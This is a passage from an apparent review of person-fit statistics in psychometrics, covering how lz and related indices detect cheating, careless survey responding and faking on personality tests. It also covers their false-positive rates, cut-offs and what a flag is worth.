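Because γ is negative, the adjustment moves any value below −1 up towards zero. Pattern D from the six-item test, which misses the easiest item and solves the hardest, moves from −2.24 to −1.93. A normal distribution puts 1.2 percent of respondents below −2.24 and 2.7 percent below −1.93. The exact share of honest respondents with three right answers who fit at least as badly as pattern D is 4.0 percent, so the adjustment corrects only about half of the error on this very short test. In the simulations, it kept the false-positive rates near the target without exceeding it and reduced detection power only slightly.

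For the Rasch model, the exact share can be computed without any of these corrections. Molenaar and Hoijtink recommend comparing a respondent's answer pattern only with other patterns that have the same total score, which avoids estimating the trait level. An analyst can do this by hand for the 20 patterns with three right answers on the six-item test. A sixty-item test has about 10^17 patterns with thirty right answers, so for tests that long they use simulation or an approximation. The recommendation depends on the total score being sufficient for the trait level, which is no longer true once items differ in discrimination. That may be why Meijer and Sijtsma, in *Methodology Review*, find sound person-fit methods for the Rasch model but report that for other models the theoretical and actual distributions of most statistics differ on tests of short and moderate length.

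### When the item model is wrong

All of these corrections assume that the item curves are right. Suppose an analyst applies the Rasch model to multiple-choice items that anyone can guess correctly one time in four. The Rasch curve gives a student at trait level −2 about a 2 percent chance of solving the hardest of the six items, whose difficulty is 2. The true figure, with guessing, is 26 percent. A weak student who guesses normally will therefore often look like someone who had help. For a student at trait level 2, the two figures are 50 and 62 percent, and the mistake hardly matters. Fitting the model to real data would shift the difficulties somewhat, but no Rasch curve can match the true one at both ends of the scale.

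The simulation study *Performance of Person-Fit Statistics Under Model Misspecification* found that, with some combinations of true and assumed item models, the false-positive rate was greatly inflated at particular trait levels even though the rate over all respondents was fairly accurate. Respondents with extreme trait levels were the most likely to be affected. As a hypothetical example, if an exam's false-positive rate is 23 percent for the weakest tenth of honest candidates and 3 percent for the rest, the overall rate is 5 percent. An exam board that checked only the overall rate would miss the high rate among the weakest candidates.

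Meijer and Tendeiro (2012), in *The Use of the lz and lz\* Person-Fit Statistics*, advise analysts to check how well the item model fits before using it to judge any respondent, and call a correct null distribution only a first step. The advice is sound, but an overall test of model fit can miss misfit confined to the extremes of the trait range, where there are few respondents. Plotting the share of flagged respondents against the estimated trait level is a useful additional check, although a peak at one end does not by itself show whether the model is wrong there or the respondents are aberrant.

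### Several traits in one test

Scoring a test that measures two traits as if it measured one is a special case of using a wrong model. Suppose the three easy items of the six-item test are algebra problems and the three hard ones are geometry problems, and a student has an ability of −1 in algebra and +1 in geometry. If this student gets three items right, the chance that lz falls below −1.65 is 27 percent, against 4 percent for a student who is equally good at both. Such a result is a false positive, because the student is not responding aberrantly. Larger samples do not change the false positive rate, and longer tests raise it, because each added item makes the uneven profile easier to detect.

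The remedy is to use the combined lz with a separate estimate for each trait. *Statistic lz based person-fit methods for non-cognitive multiscale measures* (Conijn, Emons and Sijtsma) proposes this approach for questionnaires made up of short subscales. But each additional estimate is fitted to the answers, which reduces the variance further. *Asymptotically Corrected Person Fit Statistics for Multidimensional Constructs with Simple Structure* (Hong, Lin and Cheng, 2021) extended lz* to several traits and any number of answer options, and simulated 100,000 honest respondents in each condition. The table gives the percentage flagged at the 5 percent level.

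| | lz | lz* |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, 16 yes/no items | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| Five traits, 16 yes/no items each | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| One trait, 16 five-point items | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Five traits, 16 five-point items each | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Five traits, 64 yes/no items each | 0.0 | 4.7 |

These respondents all had a trait level of 0, where the six-item test needs no correction. Hong and colleagues simulated tests with randomly drawn item difficulties and discriminations, so the log-odds in those tests did not cancel.

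With five traits and yes/no items, the uncorrected lz flagged almost nobody. Measuring several traits therefore raises the false-positive rate when the analyst ignores them and lowers it when the analyst models them. The corrected statistic, lz*, recovers most of this loss only when there are many items, and even with 64 items per trait its rate was slightly below 5 percent. More answer options also tended to lower the rate for lz*, though not at every step. Most personality questionnaires measure several traits with few items per trait and use rating scales, so lz* is more likely to be slightly too lenient on them than too strict, provided the model is right.

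### Item parameters from contaminated samples

When the sample behind the item parameters includes careless or dishonest respondents, the effect on false positives depends on what those respondents did.

If a tenth of a large group of respondents at trait level 0 answer at random, the share who pass the easiest of the six items falls from 88 to 84 percent, and the share who pass the hardest rises from 12 to 16 percent. Their estimated difficulties shrink from ±2 to about ±1.7. The fitted model then predicts more slips and lucky guesses than honest respondents make, so a person-fit test based on it is less likely to flag anyone, including careless respondents.

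Leaked items have a different effect, in that they can make an able student's honest failure look like a suspicious slip on an easy item. If three in ten of the same group have seen the hardest item in advance, 38 percent pass it and its estimated difficulty drops from 2 to about 0.5. An honest student at trait level 2 still fails it half the time, but the fitted model now puts the probability of failure at only 18 percent.

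One response is to clean the sample repeatedly. The analyst estimates the item parameters, computes a person-fit statistic for everyone, removes the respondents it flags, and re-estimates the parameters from those who remain, repeating the process until the parameters settle. But the first round relies on the contaminated parameters, so with enough leaked items it may remove honest respondents and keep the cheaters. Even if no one in the sample is aberrant, a 5 percent cut-off removes about one person in twenty, specifically those with the most irregular patterns. The remaining answers are more regular than those of a full sample, so ordinary irregularity looks more suspicious in later rounds. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* objects that such methods discard information and use the same data both to judge the respondents and to estimate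 the parameters. The second objection also applies to giving poorly fitting respondents less weight instead of removing them.

The same paper proposes a robust estimation method for the Rasch model that needs no separate step for judging respondents. Ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation gives every respondent the same weight. The robust method multiplies each respondent's influence by the probability of their pattern raised to a power β, and adds a term to offset the resulting bias. Setting β to 0 gives the ordinary method. Pattern A is about 1,100 times as probable as pattern B, so pattern B has half the influence of pattern A when β is 0.1 and about a thirtieth when β is 0.5. In simulations with several kinds of aberrant answers, the robust estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods. In a clean sample, the method loses some precision because honest respondents with rare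 patterns also lose influence. Choosing β therefore involves guessing how contaminated the sample is. The method would do little to reduce the influence of a candidate who memorised the whole exam, since a perfect score fits the model well.

Hong and colleagues applied lz* to an online questionnaire on five personality traits. They estimated the item parameters from 15,000 randomly chosen respondents and screened the other 4,717. The uncorrected statistic flagged 12.5 percent of those screened, and the corrected lz* flagged 16.5 percent. Splitting the sample does not keep careless people out of the item parameter estimation, because the 15,000 presumably contain the same proportion of them as the rest. Nobody's true status is known, so the figures could reflect widespread carelessness, a model that does not quite fit, or both.

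### Choosing a cut-off

*An Examination of Different Methods of Setting Cutoff Values in Person Fit* (Mousavi, Cui and Rogers, 2019) uses a simulation to compare four ways of setting cut-offs. These include fixed values, either taken from a theoretical distribution or set by convention, and percentiles of an empirical distribution.

A theoretical cut-off such as −1.65 takes no extra work and means the same thing in every study, but its accuracy depends on the normal approximation. The approximation is good at the 5 percent level for lz* on a test of 72 items, but the cut-off may flag almost no one when applied to uncorrected lz on a questionnaire with several traits.

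Simulation can produce cut-offs for a specific test without relying on the normal distribution. Armstrong, Stoumbos and colleagues (2007), in *On the Performance of the lZ Person-Fit Statistic*, simulated 10,000 honest examinees at each of 61 trait levels between −3 and 3 and computed lz for each examinee. They used the 500th lowest value at each level as the 5 percent cut-off and interpolated between levels. On 121-item tests with various item parameters, these cut-offs gave false-positive rates between 4.2 and 6.0 percent at every trait level the researchers examined. This method accounts for the long lower tail and for differences between trait levels. However, Armstrong and colleagues calculated lz at the true trait level. Real examinees' trait levels have to be estimated, so the simulation should estimate them for simulated examinees too. Otherwise, the cut-offs will be too low. The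 simulation also assumes an item model, so if the real items allow guessing and the simulated ones do not, the cut-offs will be wrong in the same places as the theoretical ones.

A cut-off at the lowest 5 percent of the actual sample needs no model of the distribution, and it suits group-based statistics such as U3. But it fixes the number of flags in advance. In a sample of 1,000 it flags 50 people even if everyone answered honestly, and if 200 are aberrant it can detect at most a quarter of them. It ranks respondents for follow-up but does not show whether any of them is aberrant.

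The percentile is more informative if it comes from a separate group that the analyst has good reason to think answered honestly, such as volunteers who took the test with nothing at stake. The cut-off then reflects real answers, including any misfit between the items and the model. But such groups tend to be small. With 200 people, the 5 percent cut-off depends on the ten lowest values, and the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent. The group also has to resemble the people under examination in everything except honesty. If the volunteers are mostly students of average ability, a cut-off based on their results may flag too many honest candidates at either end of the ability scale.

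## How many aberrant respondents are caught, and what a flag is worth

The cut-off roughly determines how many honest respondents a method will flag. How many aberrant respondents it catches depends on the statistic, the test and what those respondents did. For any one kind of aberrance, researchers can calculate the highest detection rate that a statistic could reach and compare lz and other statistics against it.

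### The highest possible detection rate

Michael Levine and Fritz Drasgow called their method for reaching this limit optimal appropriateness measurement, "appropriateness measurement" being an older name for person-fit analysis. The analyst specifies two models, one for honest respondents and one for a particular kind of aberrant respondent. The optimal index for a response pattern u is the likelihood ratio

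LR(u) = P_aberrant(u) / P_honest(u)

A ratio of 10 means the pattern is ten times as probable from someone who cheated in the specified way as from someone honest.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other function of the answers can detect more aberrant respondents at the same false-positive rate. Any method that uses only the answers amounts to a list of response patterns to flag. Each pattern on the list adds its probability among honest respondents to the false-positive rate and its probability among aberrant respondents to the detection rate. If the analyst will accept 5 percent false positives, the best list ranks patterns by the ratio of their probability among aberrant respondents to their probability among honest ones, and includes them from the highest ratio down until the false-positive rate reaches 5 percent. Any other list with the same false-positive rate replaces some of these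 patterns with ones that have lower ratios, and so detects fewer aberrant respondents.

Suppose everyone who takes the six-item test has a trait level of 0, and some of them have seen the two hardest items in advance. An honest respondent passes both items with probability .27 × .12, or about .032. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 31 for any pattern with both items right, and 0 for every other pattern. Flagging everyone who passes both items catches all the cheaters and 3.2 percent of the honest respondents. Using lz with a cut-off of −1.65 catches 75 percent of the cheaters and 8.0 percent of the honest respondents. It misses cheaters who pass items 1 to 3 and fail item 4, because their lz is only −1.4.

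The likelihood ratio performs better because it uses information about which items leaked. If the two easiest items had leaked instead, the same rule would flag 3.2 percent of both cheaters and honest respondents.

Investigators rarely know which items leaked, and they never know the trait level. Drasgow, Levine and colleagues (1990), in *Evaluation of Optimal Appropriateness Measurement for Use in Practical Settings*, assumed only that a cheater had the answers to a fixed number of items, and treated all items as equally likely to be among them. To deal with the trait level, they averaged the probability of each pattern over the distribution of ability f(θ):

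P_honest(u) = ∫ P(u | θ) f(θ) dθ

with a similar average for cheaters.

They applied this to an American military entrance exam, using a verbal test of 50 items and a quantitative test of 54. They simulated cheating by marking 5, 10 or 15 randomly chosen items on each test as right, whatever the original answers. They then compared the simulated cheaters with honest examinees who had similar total scores, as an administrator would when checking people who had barely reached a pass mark. The table gives the percentage of cheaters detected at a 5 percent false-positive rate, with both tests combined and each answer scored right or wrong.

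| Score range and items leaked per test | Optimal index, simulated data | lz, simulated data | Optimal index, real data | lz, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th–24th percentile, 5 items | 25 | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 20th–24th percentile, 10 items | 60 | 51 | 58 | 45 |
| 50th–54th percentile, 5 items | 16 | 12 | 17 | 12 |
| 50th–54th percentile, 10 items | 35 | 24 | 30 | 20 |
| 50th–54th percentile, 15 items | 62 | 44 | 54 | 39 |

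(On real data the "optimal" index is only approximately optimal, since the item model is itself an approximation.)

With five leaked items per test, even the best possible method of detecting cheaters from their answers misses at least three in four. A right answer looks the same whether it comes from a leak or a lucky guess, and an examinee of average ability would have got many of the leaked items right anyway.

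At this false-positive rate, lz reaches about 70 to 85 percent of the optimal detection rate. It falls further short when the cut-off is stricter. At 1 percent false positives, in the simulated condition with 15 leaked items per test, lz detected 23 percent of cheaters and the optimal index detected 36 percent. *Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores* (Drasgow and Levine, 1986) had found a similar ratio on a long test of a single trait, where lz detected about 65 percent as many cheaters as the optimal index at low false-positive rates. On that test, lz was also far from optimal for scores that were too low, such as those of people with reading problems or a poor test-taking strategy.

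Despite this advantage, testing programmes seldom use optimal indices. Steinkamp (2017), in *Identifying Aberrant Responding*, explains that each kind of aberrance needs its own model, fitted to the particular test, and that these models take a lot of time to build and maintain. In experiments by Drasgow and colleagues, an optimal index still worked well when they assumed the wrong number of leaked items or the wrong distribution of ability. But detection fell substantially when the test measured two traits with a correlation of .70 and the index was built for only one.

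### The comparison of 36 statistics

Most researchers have instead compared general-purpose statistics with one another. The best-known comparison is by George Karabatsos, who in 2003 tested 36 person-fit statistics on data simulated from the Rasch model. According to *Person-Fit as an Index of Inattentive Responding* (Beck, Albano and Smith, 2019), he combined five types of aberrant answering with four proportions of aberrant respondents and three test lengths, for a total of 60 conditions.

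He ranked the statistics by the area under the curve (AUC), which doesn't require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen aberrant respondent gets a more suspicious value than a randomly chosen honest one. The AUC is .5 for a statistic that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

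The group-based statistic HT performed best overall, but U3 was best at detecting respondents who answered at random. Guttman errors and lz had acceptable accuracy but never outperformed both HT and U3. HT and the raw log-likelihood had the best detection rates across short, medium and long tests.

Later work has made the ranking less certain. Karabatsos pooled his simulated data sets before computing the AUC, so an aberrant respondent in one data set was in effect compared with honest respondents in others, whereas an analyst in practice has one test and one sample. Sinharay (2017) revisited the simulations in *Are the Nonparametric Person-Fit Statistics More Powerful Than Their Parametric Counterparts?* and, according to Beck and colleagues, found that the statistics without an item model did less well when the curves were computed separately for each data set. Beck and colleagues also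 cite a study in which a statistic based on factor analysis detected cheating better than both HT and lz under some conditions, but every statistic did poorly under others.

Choosing a cut-off is also difficult. In *A Comment on the HT Person Fit Statistic*, Linacre quotes Karabatsos's finding that an HT of .22 best separated aberrant from honest examinees, but suggests that each data set may need its own simulation to find the right value. Because HT depends on the group, the false-positive rate of a fixed cut-off varies between groups.

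### What makes detection easier or harder

Aberrant respondents are easier to detect on longer tests. If a respondent answers a fixed share of the items aberrantly, the expected drop in the numerator of lz grows in proportion to the number of items, while the numerator's standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. If a certain kind of carelessness gives an average lz of −1 on a 20-item test, it would give an average of −2 on an 80-item test of the same kind. With a cut-off of −1.65 and a normal distribution, the detection rate would rise from 26 to 64 percent.

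The respondent's trait level matters at least as much. Armstrong and colleagues simulated examinees who had the answers to some items on a 121-item test with a wide range of difficulty. The table shows the percentage of these examinees that lz detected at a 5 percent false-positive rate.

| Trait level | Wrong answers that 18 leaked items turned into right ones | Detected, 18 items leaked | Detected, 24 items leaked | Detected, 36 items leaked |
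|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.5 | 13.2 | 95 | 99.6 | 100 |
| −1 | 9.9 | 52 | 72 | 96 |
| 0 | 7.3 | 21 | 30 | 52 |

The weakest examinees gained most from the leak and were also the easiest to catch. An average examinee already knew the answers to more than half of the 18 leaked items, and the correct answers gained from the leak were less surprising at that ability. At trait level −1 with 18 leaked items, lz detected 87 percent of cheaters when a blind guess succeeded about one time in ten, but only 34 percent when it succeeded one time in four, because a cheater's correct answers are less surprising when guesses often succeed.

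Detection can also be worse than chance. When Armstrong and colleagues restricted the items to difficulties between −2.7 and −1, lz flagged 5 percent of honest examinees at trait level −1, but only 0.9 percent of those with 18 leaked items and 0.07 percent of those with 36. No item's difficulty exceeded these examinees' trait level, so extra correct answers made their response patterns more regular. On such a test, most examinees flagged for unusually low lz values would be honest.

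All of these rates assume that the analyst knows the true trait level, in which case more aberrant answers usually make detection easier. When the trait level is estimated, more aberrant answers can make detection harder. *An Iterative Scale Purification Procedure on lz* reports from earlier research that the power of lz rises with the share of aberrant items up to a point and then falls. When most of the answers are aberrant, the trait estimate mostly reflects them, and the few honest answers begin to look aberrant.

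The same paper proposes a way to protect the estimate from aberrant answers. The procedure computes a standardised residual for each answer, excludes answers with large residuals, re-estimates the trait level, and repeats until the set of excluded answers stops changing. It then calculates lz for the full pattern at the final estimate. In the paper's simulations, which used 40 items, this improved both the false-positive rate and detection. For the average respondent whose advance knowledge of item 6 raised the estimate from 0 to 0.96, the success on that item has a squared residual of 2.8, just above 2.71, one of the paper's cut-offs. Excluding the item lowers the estimate to 0.12, but lz moves only from −0.3 to −0.4, because one leaked item out of six is too little evidence.

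Aberrant respondents are harder to detect when there are more of them, as Karabatsos found for his statistics in general. One reason is that their responses contaminate the item parameter estimates and group norms. In pilot runs for the purification paper, some discrimination estimates under the three-parameter model turned negative once more than 30 percent of examinees cheated. A negative discrimination means that able respondents are less likely than weak ones to pass the item. The estimates turned negative because weak examinees who cheated were answering hard items correctly.

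### From simulated to real respondents

Researchers who simulate aberrance have to specify exactly how aberrant respondents behave. A simulated cheater typically answers every leaked item correctly and every other item honestly, whereas a real one may misremember half the leaked answers or study so little that the other answers get worse too. *A systematic review of the methodology for person fit research* (Rupp, 2013) examines how the design of simulation studies limits what researchers can conclude from them. For example, the ranking in the 36-statistic comparison applies only to tests that fit the Rasch model and to five particular ways of simulating aberrance. Meijer and Sijtsma had already noted in their review that detection rates depend on the type of misfit.

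The military study added the same artificial cheating to simulated and real answers, and detection was moderately lower in the real data. Part of the reason may be that some people in the real comparison group had not answered honestly. The index is the ratio of how probable an examinee's answers are under cheating on ten items per test to how probable they are under honest answering. In the version that also used the choice of wrong option, the highest 5 percent of simulated honest examinees from the lower score range had ratios of at least 2.1, while the highest 5 percent of the real group had ratios of at least 5.4. Drasgow and colleagues suggest that some of these supposedly normal examinees may have been coached, though a poorly fitting item model could also raise the ratios.

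On real exams, lz is also too lenient because it relies on estimated trait levels. *lz Person-Fit Index to Identify Misfit Students With Achievement Test Data* examined 20 exams taken by more than 3,200 college students. The distribution of lz did not match the theoretical one, and the index flagged too few of the potentially misfitting patterns. The corrected lz* addresses part of this problem, but it does not remove the differences between real and simulated cheating.

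Computer-generated data seem particularly misleading for carelessness, because a program can produce purely random answers, which people rarely give. *Careless responding detection revisited* cites earlier work in which detection rates were much lower for answers from people acting carelessly than for random numbers.

### Careless survey respondents

Researchers can catch careless survey respondents with simpler checks than person-fit statistics. They can measure how fast someone answers, count the longest run of identical answers (the longstring index), or include bogus items, such as a claim never to have brushed one's teeth. *Careless responding detection revisited* compared such checks with person-fit statistics in experiments where the researchers knew who was careless because they had assigned people to respond that way.

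In the first experiment, 357 Swiss conscripts watched a five-minute video of an officer candidate and rated his personality on 60 items. One group answered carefully, one became careless after the first two thirds of the questionnaire, and one was careless throughout. The careless groups were told to show little interest and finish quickly without being caught. Half of the items were reversed. In a second experiment, with 341 conscripts, all the items for each trait pointed in the same direction. The table gives the AUC for each method.

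| | Reversed items, last third careless | Reversed items, all careless | No reversed items, last third careless | No reversed items, all careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lz | .81 | .71 | .81 | .70 |
| Normed Guttman errors | .81 | .71 | .78 | .69 |
| HT | .77 | .79 | .76 | .84 |
| Agreement between halves of each scale | .86 | .88 | .77 | .84 |
| Response time | .68 | .87 | no better than chance | .85 |
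| Longest run of identical answers | no better than chance | .64 | no better than chance | no better than chance |
| Three bogus items | .66 | .76 | .62 | .83 |

The ranking depends on how much of the questionnaire people answered carelessly. Average response time works well for people who rush through everything, but if someone rushes through only twenty of sixty items, the forty slower answers mask the quick ones in the average. lz works better for people who are careless on only part of the questionnaire. Their careful answers keep the trait estimate close to what it would be if they had answered everything carefully, so the careless answers stand out. When someone answers everything carelessly, the estimate partly fits the careless answers, and they stand out less. This agrees with the finding that the power of lz first rises and then falls as the share of aberrant items grows.

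Combining methods improved detection considerably. At a 5 percent false-positive rate in the first experiment, all the effective indirect methods together detected 69 percent of the partly careless and 73 percent of the wholly careless respondents, while the bogus items detected 35 and 47 percent. In the second experiment, the combination detected 51 and 72 percent, and the bogus items 12 and 47 percent. The researchers fitted the combination to the same few hundred people it then classified, so its detection rates would probably be lower in a new sample.

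The longstring index may have done poorly partly because of the instructions, since someone trying not to get caught will avoid ticking the same box thirty times. Each item in these experiments also appeared on its own page, which makes long runs less convenient. Ordinary survey respondents have little reason to avoid detection. In *More than just noise* (2026), respondents who failed a question telling them which option to choose had a longest run of 15 identical answers on average, compared with 9 among those who passed. The two groups still overlapped a good deal, as the standard deviation among those who failed was about 9.

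Person-fit statistics did much worse when Beck and colleagues tried them on two rounds of a real survey of calculus students. They measured carelessness with a single item that told students to choose option 4. HT had an AUC of .66 in both rounds, while lz had .59 and .61 and response time had .61 and .57. Guttman errors and U3 had about .51, barely above the .50 expected by chance. The low values are partly due to the item used to measure carelessness, since a student who answers at random passes it one time in five and an attentive student can misread it. The survey also had four subscales, and Beck and colleagues suggest that analysing each separately might have given different results.

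One common criterion for choosing a cut-off gives equal weight to the detection rate and the false-positive rate. It takes no account of how few respondents are careless, so it can exclude too many people. By this criterion, the best cut-off for HT was .22 in one round and .21 in the other, very close to the value from Karabatsos's simulations. In the second round, this cut-off excluded 669 of 3,505 students, about twice as many as had failed the instructed item. The corresponding cut-off for lz was +0.60 and excluded more than half the sample.

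Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026) report in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* that there is no clear theoretical or statistical rule for setting such cut-offs, and that small changes in them have repeatedly led to very different numbers of excluded respondents. They also note that each index is sensitive to only one type of carelessness, so straight runs of "agree" and random answers need different checks.

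### What a flag is worth

Someone interpreting a flag needs to know the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged respondents who are in fact aberrant, rather than the detection rate. The positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate.

Suppose a method has a detection rate of 50 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent, and 1,000 people take a test.

| | 200 aberrant respondents | 20 aberrant respondents |
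|---|---|---|
| Aberrant respondents flagged | 100 | 10 |
| Other respondents flagged | 40 | 49 |
| Total flags | 140 | 59 |
| Positive predictive value | 71% | 17% |

The method is equally accurate in both cases. But when only 20 respondents are aberrant, 980 others can produce false positives, and 5 percent of 980 is far more than half of 20. In general, with base rate π, detection rate D and false-positive rate F,

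positive predictive value = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

With these values of D and F, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. About 10 percent of the students in Beck and colleagues' survey failed the instructed item. If that were the true rate of carelessness, just over half of the flags would be correct.

A stricter cut-off makes a flag more likely to be correct but catches fewer aberrant respondents. Suppose 10,000 candidates have scores near the average, and 200 of them had the answers to 15 items on each of the two military tests. The rates for lz in the simulated data would give the following results.

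| False-positive rate | Cheaters flagged | Honest candidates flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 88 | 490 | 15% |
| 1% | 46 | 98 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | about 50% |

The strictest cut-off misses 190 of the 200 cheaters, and a flag is still no more likely to be right than wrong. Even with the optimal index, only about 20 percent of flags at the 5 percent level would be right, because it would flag 124 cheaters along with the same 490 honest candidates.

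The base rate is usually unknown as well, and analysts may not be able to infer it from the number of flags, since 59 flags among 1,000 candidates is close to the 50 expected if everyone was honest.

### Why a flag needs other evidence

Tendeiro and Meijer (2014), in *Detection of invalid test scores*, note that guidelines for fair educational testing advise using person-fit statistics to check individual scores, which is a much weaker step than cancelling them. Steinkamp lists the harms a false accusation can do to a candidate, including lost wages, a refused university place and psychological harm. Ignoring cheating can also do harm, such as by giving a professional licence to someone who may endanger the public. The stakes are lower in a survey, where a researcher who drops a few careful respondents mainly loses some data. Even there, Beck and colleagues advise against excluding anyone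 because of a single measure.

Testing organisations therefore look for other evidence before they penalise a candidate. If 20 in 1,000 respondents are aberrant, the odds that a given respondent is aberrant are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A flag multiplies these odds by D/F, which is 10 in the example, to give 10 to 49. If a second method with the same error rates also flags the person, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the odds rise to 100 to 49, a probability of 67 percent.

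The condition that the errors are unrelated is easy to violate. A low lz and a large number of Guttman errors are both calculated from the same answers, so a student who missed a basic topic at school may trigger both, and the second flag adds almost no evidence. Response times, a seating plan or a search of websites that trade in exam questions can provide more independent evidence. For this reason, Steinkamp recommends combining several kinds of measure, and her study combines lz with response times and the person response function.

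Even strong statistical evidence can leave room for argument. Steinkamp recounts a court case about two people who each answered 93 of 100 questions correctly on a professional certification exam. They gave the same wrong answer to five of the seven questions they missed. The suspicion rested on this match, since person-fit statistics would have revealed little about two nearly perfect papers. Consultants for the prosecution and the defence both ran simulations to estimate how probable the results were, and the lawyers used them to argue opposite conclusions. Statisticians on the defence side later wrote that, without definitive proof, deciding whether someone cheated takes subjective judgement.

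A supervised retest can supply evidence that the original answers do not contain. Drasgow and colleagues recommend using their indices to choose examinees for retesting, which suits a method with many false positives. In the example with 59 flags, 49 people would have to sit another exam unnecessarily, but they could keep their scores by doing as well again.

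## Why person-fit statistics catch some faking and miss the rest

A supervised retest can settle doubts about an exam score because candidates cannot show knowledge they do not have. But a job applicant who inflated their answers on a personality questionnaire can do so again on a retest. Whether person-fit statistics can detect this faking from the answers depends on how evenly the applicant inflated them.

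### The trait-shift argument

Suppose an applicant with an average level of conscientiousness, θ = 0, answers every statement as an honest person at θ = 1 would, perhaps by thinking of a well-organised colleague. This is a trait shift of 1. Person-fit statistics cannot detect it, for these reasons:

1. A person-fit statistic depends only on the respondent's answers and on figures that are the same for everyone, such as the item parameters. The trait level in its formula is an estimate from those same answers.
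2. A detection rule therefore amounts to a list of response patterns to flag.
3. If a faker at trait level θ makes a shift of δ on every item, each pattern u has the probability P(u | θ + δ), which is also its probability for an honest respondent at θ + δ.

Adding up these probabilities over all the flagged patterns gives

Pr(flag | faker at θ) = Σ P(u | θ + δ) = Pr(flag | honest respondent at θ + δ)

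Fakers whose shift δ is the same on every item are detected at the false-positive rate for honest respondents at the higher trait level, θ + δ. If a cut-off flags exactly 5 percent of honest respondents at every level, it flags 5 percent of these fakers too. This holds even if the size of the shift differs from person to person. Adding items doesn't help, because a longer test only brings the estimate closer to θ + δ, not to the true trait level θ. Replacing lz with lz*, U3 or HT doesn't help either.

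The likelihood ratio, the optimal index for a specified kind of aberrance, indicates what information is left. Because the total score s is sufficient for the trait level under the Rasch model, a pattern's probability splits into two factors:

P(u | θ) = P(s | θ) × P(u | s)

The last factor is the same for fakers and honest respondents, so it cancels out of the ratio, leaving P_faker(s) / P_honest(s). Therefore, on Rasch items, even the best possible test for a trait shift uses only the total score.

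### What the score and other evidence still show

A very high score is weak evidence of faking. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution, and faking raises the average by one standard deviation without changing the spread. A cut-off that flags the top 5 percent of honest respondents then catches 26 percent of the fakers. If faking raises scores by half a standard deviation, the same cut-off catches 13 percent. The honest people it flags score highest on conscientiousness, and an employer who uses the test presumably wants to hire them.

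An earlier honest score helps more. Suppose the scale has a reliability of .80, meaning that 80 percent of the variance in honest scores comes from stable differences between people. The change in an honest person's score between two sittings then has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.20), or 0.63, times the standard deviation of honest scores. If the cut-off for this change is set to flag 5 percent of honest people, it catches 47 percent of those who fake by one standard deviation of honest scores and 20 percent of those who fake by half a standard deviation. But employers rarely have an earlier honest score, because the applicant would have had to take the same questionnaire when there was nothing to gain.

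High scores on several traits can be implausible together. Someone who exaggerates their conscientiousness, emotional stability and cooperativeness may leave a normal pattern on each scale, but few people are truly near the top of all three. Statistical models that estimate a faking tendency alongside the traits also need variety across traits or items. Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024), in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*, point out that their model cannot separate faking from the trait if the test measures a single trait and, on every item, each step up the answer scale is equally more desirable. Ordinary questionnaires come close to this. Higher answers tended to be more desirable on 87.5 percent of the items in one set they cite and 94.5 percent in another.

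Other evidence has to come from outside the trait items. Zickar and Drasgow (1996), in *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement*, cite an experiment in which almost half of the job applicants claimed experience with at least one imaginary task, such as "matrixing solvency files". Those applicants also overstated their experience with real tasks. Social desirability scales similarly use statements that few people can honestly endorse, such as "I read all the editorials in the newspaper every day." But applicants can learn to recognise these statements, and Seitz and colleagues caution that the scales partly measure real personality, so some people with high scores are answering honestly.

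### Do fakers inflate every answer equally?

The argument is mathematically sound, so its practical importance depends on whether real faking is a trait shift. Zickar and Robie (1999), in *Modeling faking good on personality items*, asked military recruits to answer honestly, to fake good, or to fake good after coaching. They then fitted a graded response model to three personality scales. Faking produced a large difference in estimated trait levels, but the items mostly kept the same relation to the estimated trait, as a trait shift predicts.

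This is good evidence that faking resembles a trait shift on average, but weaker evidence that it does so in each individual. If some recruits inflate one half of the items and others inflate the other half, each recruit's pattern is uneven, but the group's average still rises on every item. Such a mixture would probably flatten the item curves somewhat. Zickar and Robie also found that faking increased the variance that items shared for reasons other than the traits. A general tendency to choose desirable answers would have this effect.

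Other studies found larger changes in the items. In *Effects of the Testing Situation on Item Responding*, Stark, Chernyshenko and colleagues (2001) compared job applicants with non-applicants on the Sixteen Personality Factor Questionnaire. They found that both items and whole scales functioned differently in the two groups, and interpreted this as evidence of faking. However, the study did not randomly assign people to the groups, so some of the difference may have another cause.

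Liu and Zhang (2020), in *An Item-Level Analysis for Detecting Faking on Personality Tests*, avoided this problem by testing the same people twice, three weeks apart. Their 568 Chinese students answered questions on conscientiousness and neuroticism, once honestly and once as if applying for a job they really wanted. Liu and Zhang treated each student's trait level as fixed and tested whether faking moved the items along the trait scale. Moving every item down by 1 has the same effect on the answers as moving the person up by 1, so only uneven movement is evidence against a trait shift. Three of 16 conscientiousness items moved significantly, as did about half of the neuroticism items, some up and some down. "Remain calm under pressure" moved by 3.6 units, while most of the other neuroticism items moved by less than half a unit. But the instruction to fake changed average scores by only 0.24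 and 0.13 standard deviations, so these students may not have tried very hard.

Real applicants also seem to fake more on some items than on others. In *Faking in High-Stakes Personality Assessments*, Seitz and Ulitzsch (2026) analysed 1,824 applicants for police training in Germany who took a personality test. Their model classified each answer, using response times as additional evidence. The estimated share of honest answers ranged from 29 to 66 percent across items, and the share that reflected only what looked desirable ranged from 8 to 52 percent. Single classifications are unreliable, as only 63 percent were correct in simulated data, but the estimates for each item average over many people.

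In *What if applicants fake their responses*, Seitz et al. (2025) modeled the answers of 3,046 job applicants. Adding a faking tendency whose effect could differ from item to item made the model fit significantly better. If every applicant had made a pure shift on each trait, the traits alone would have accounted for the answers. The added tendency may also have absorbed other kinds of misfit.

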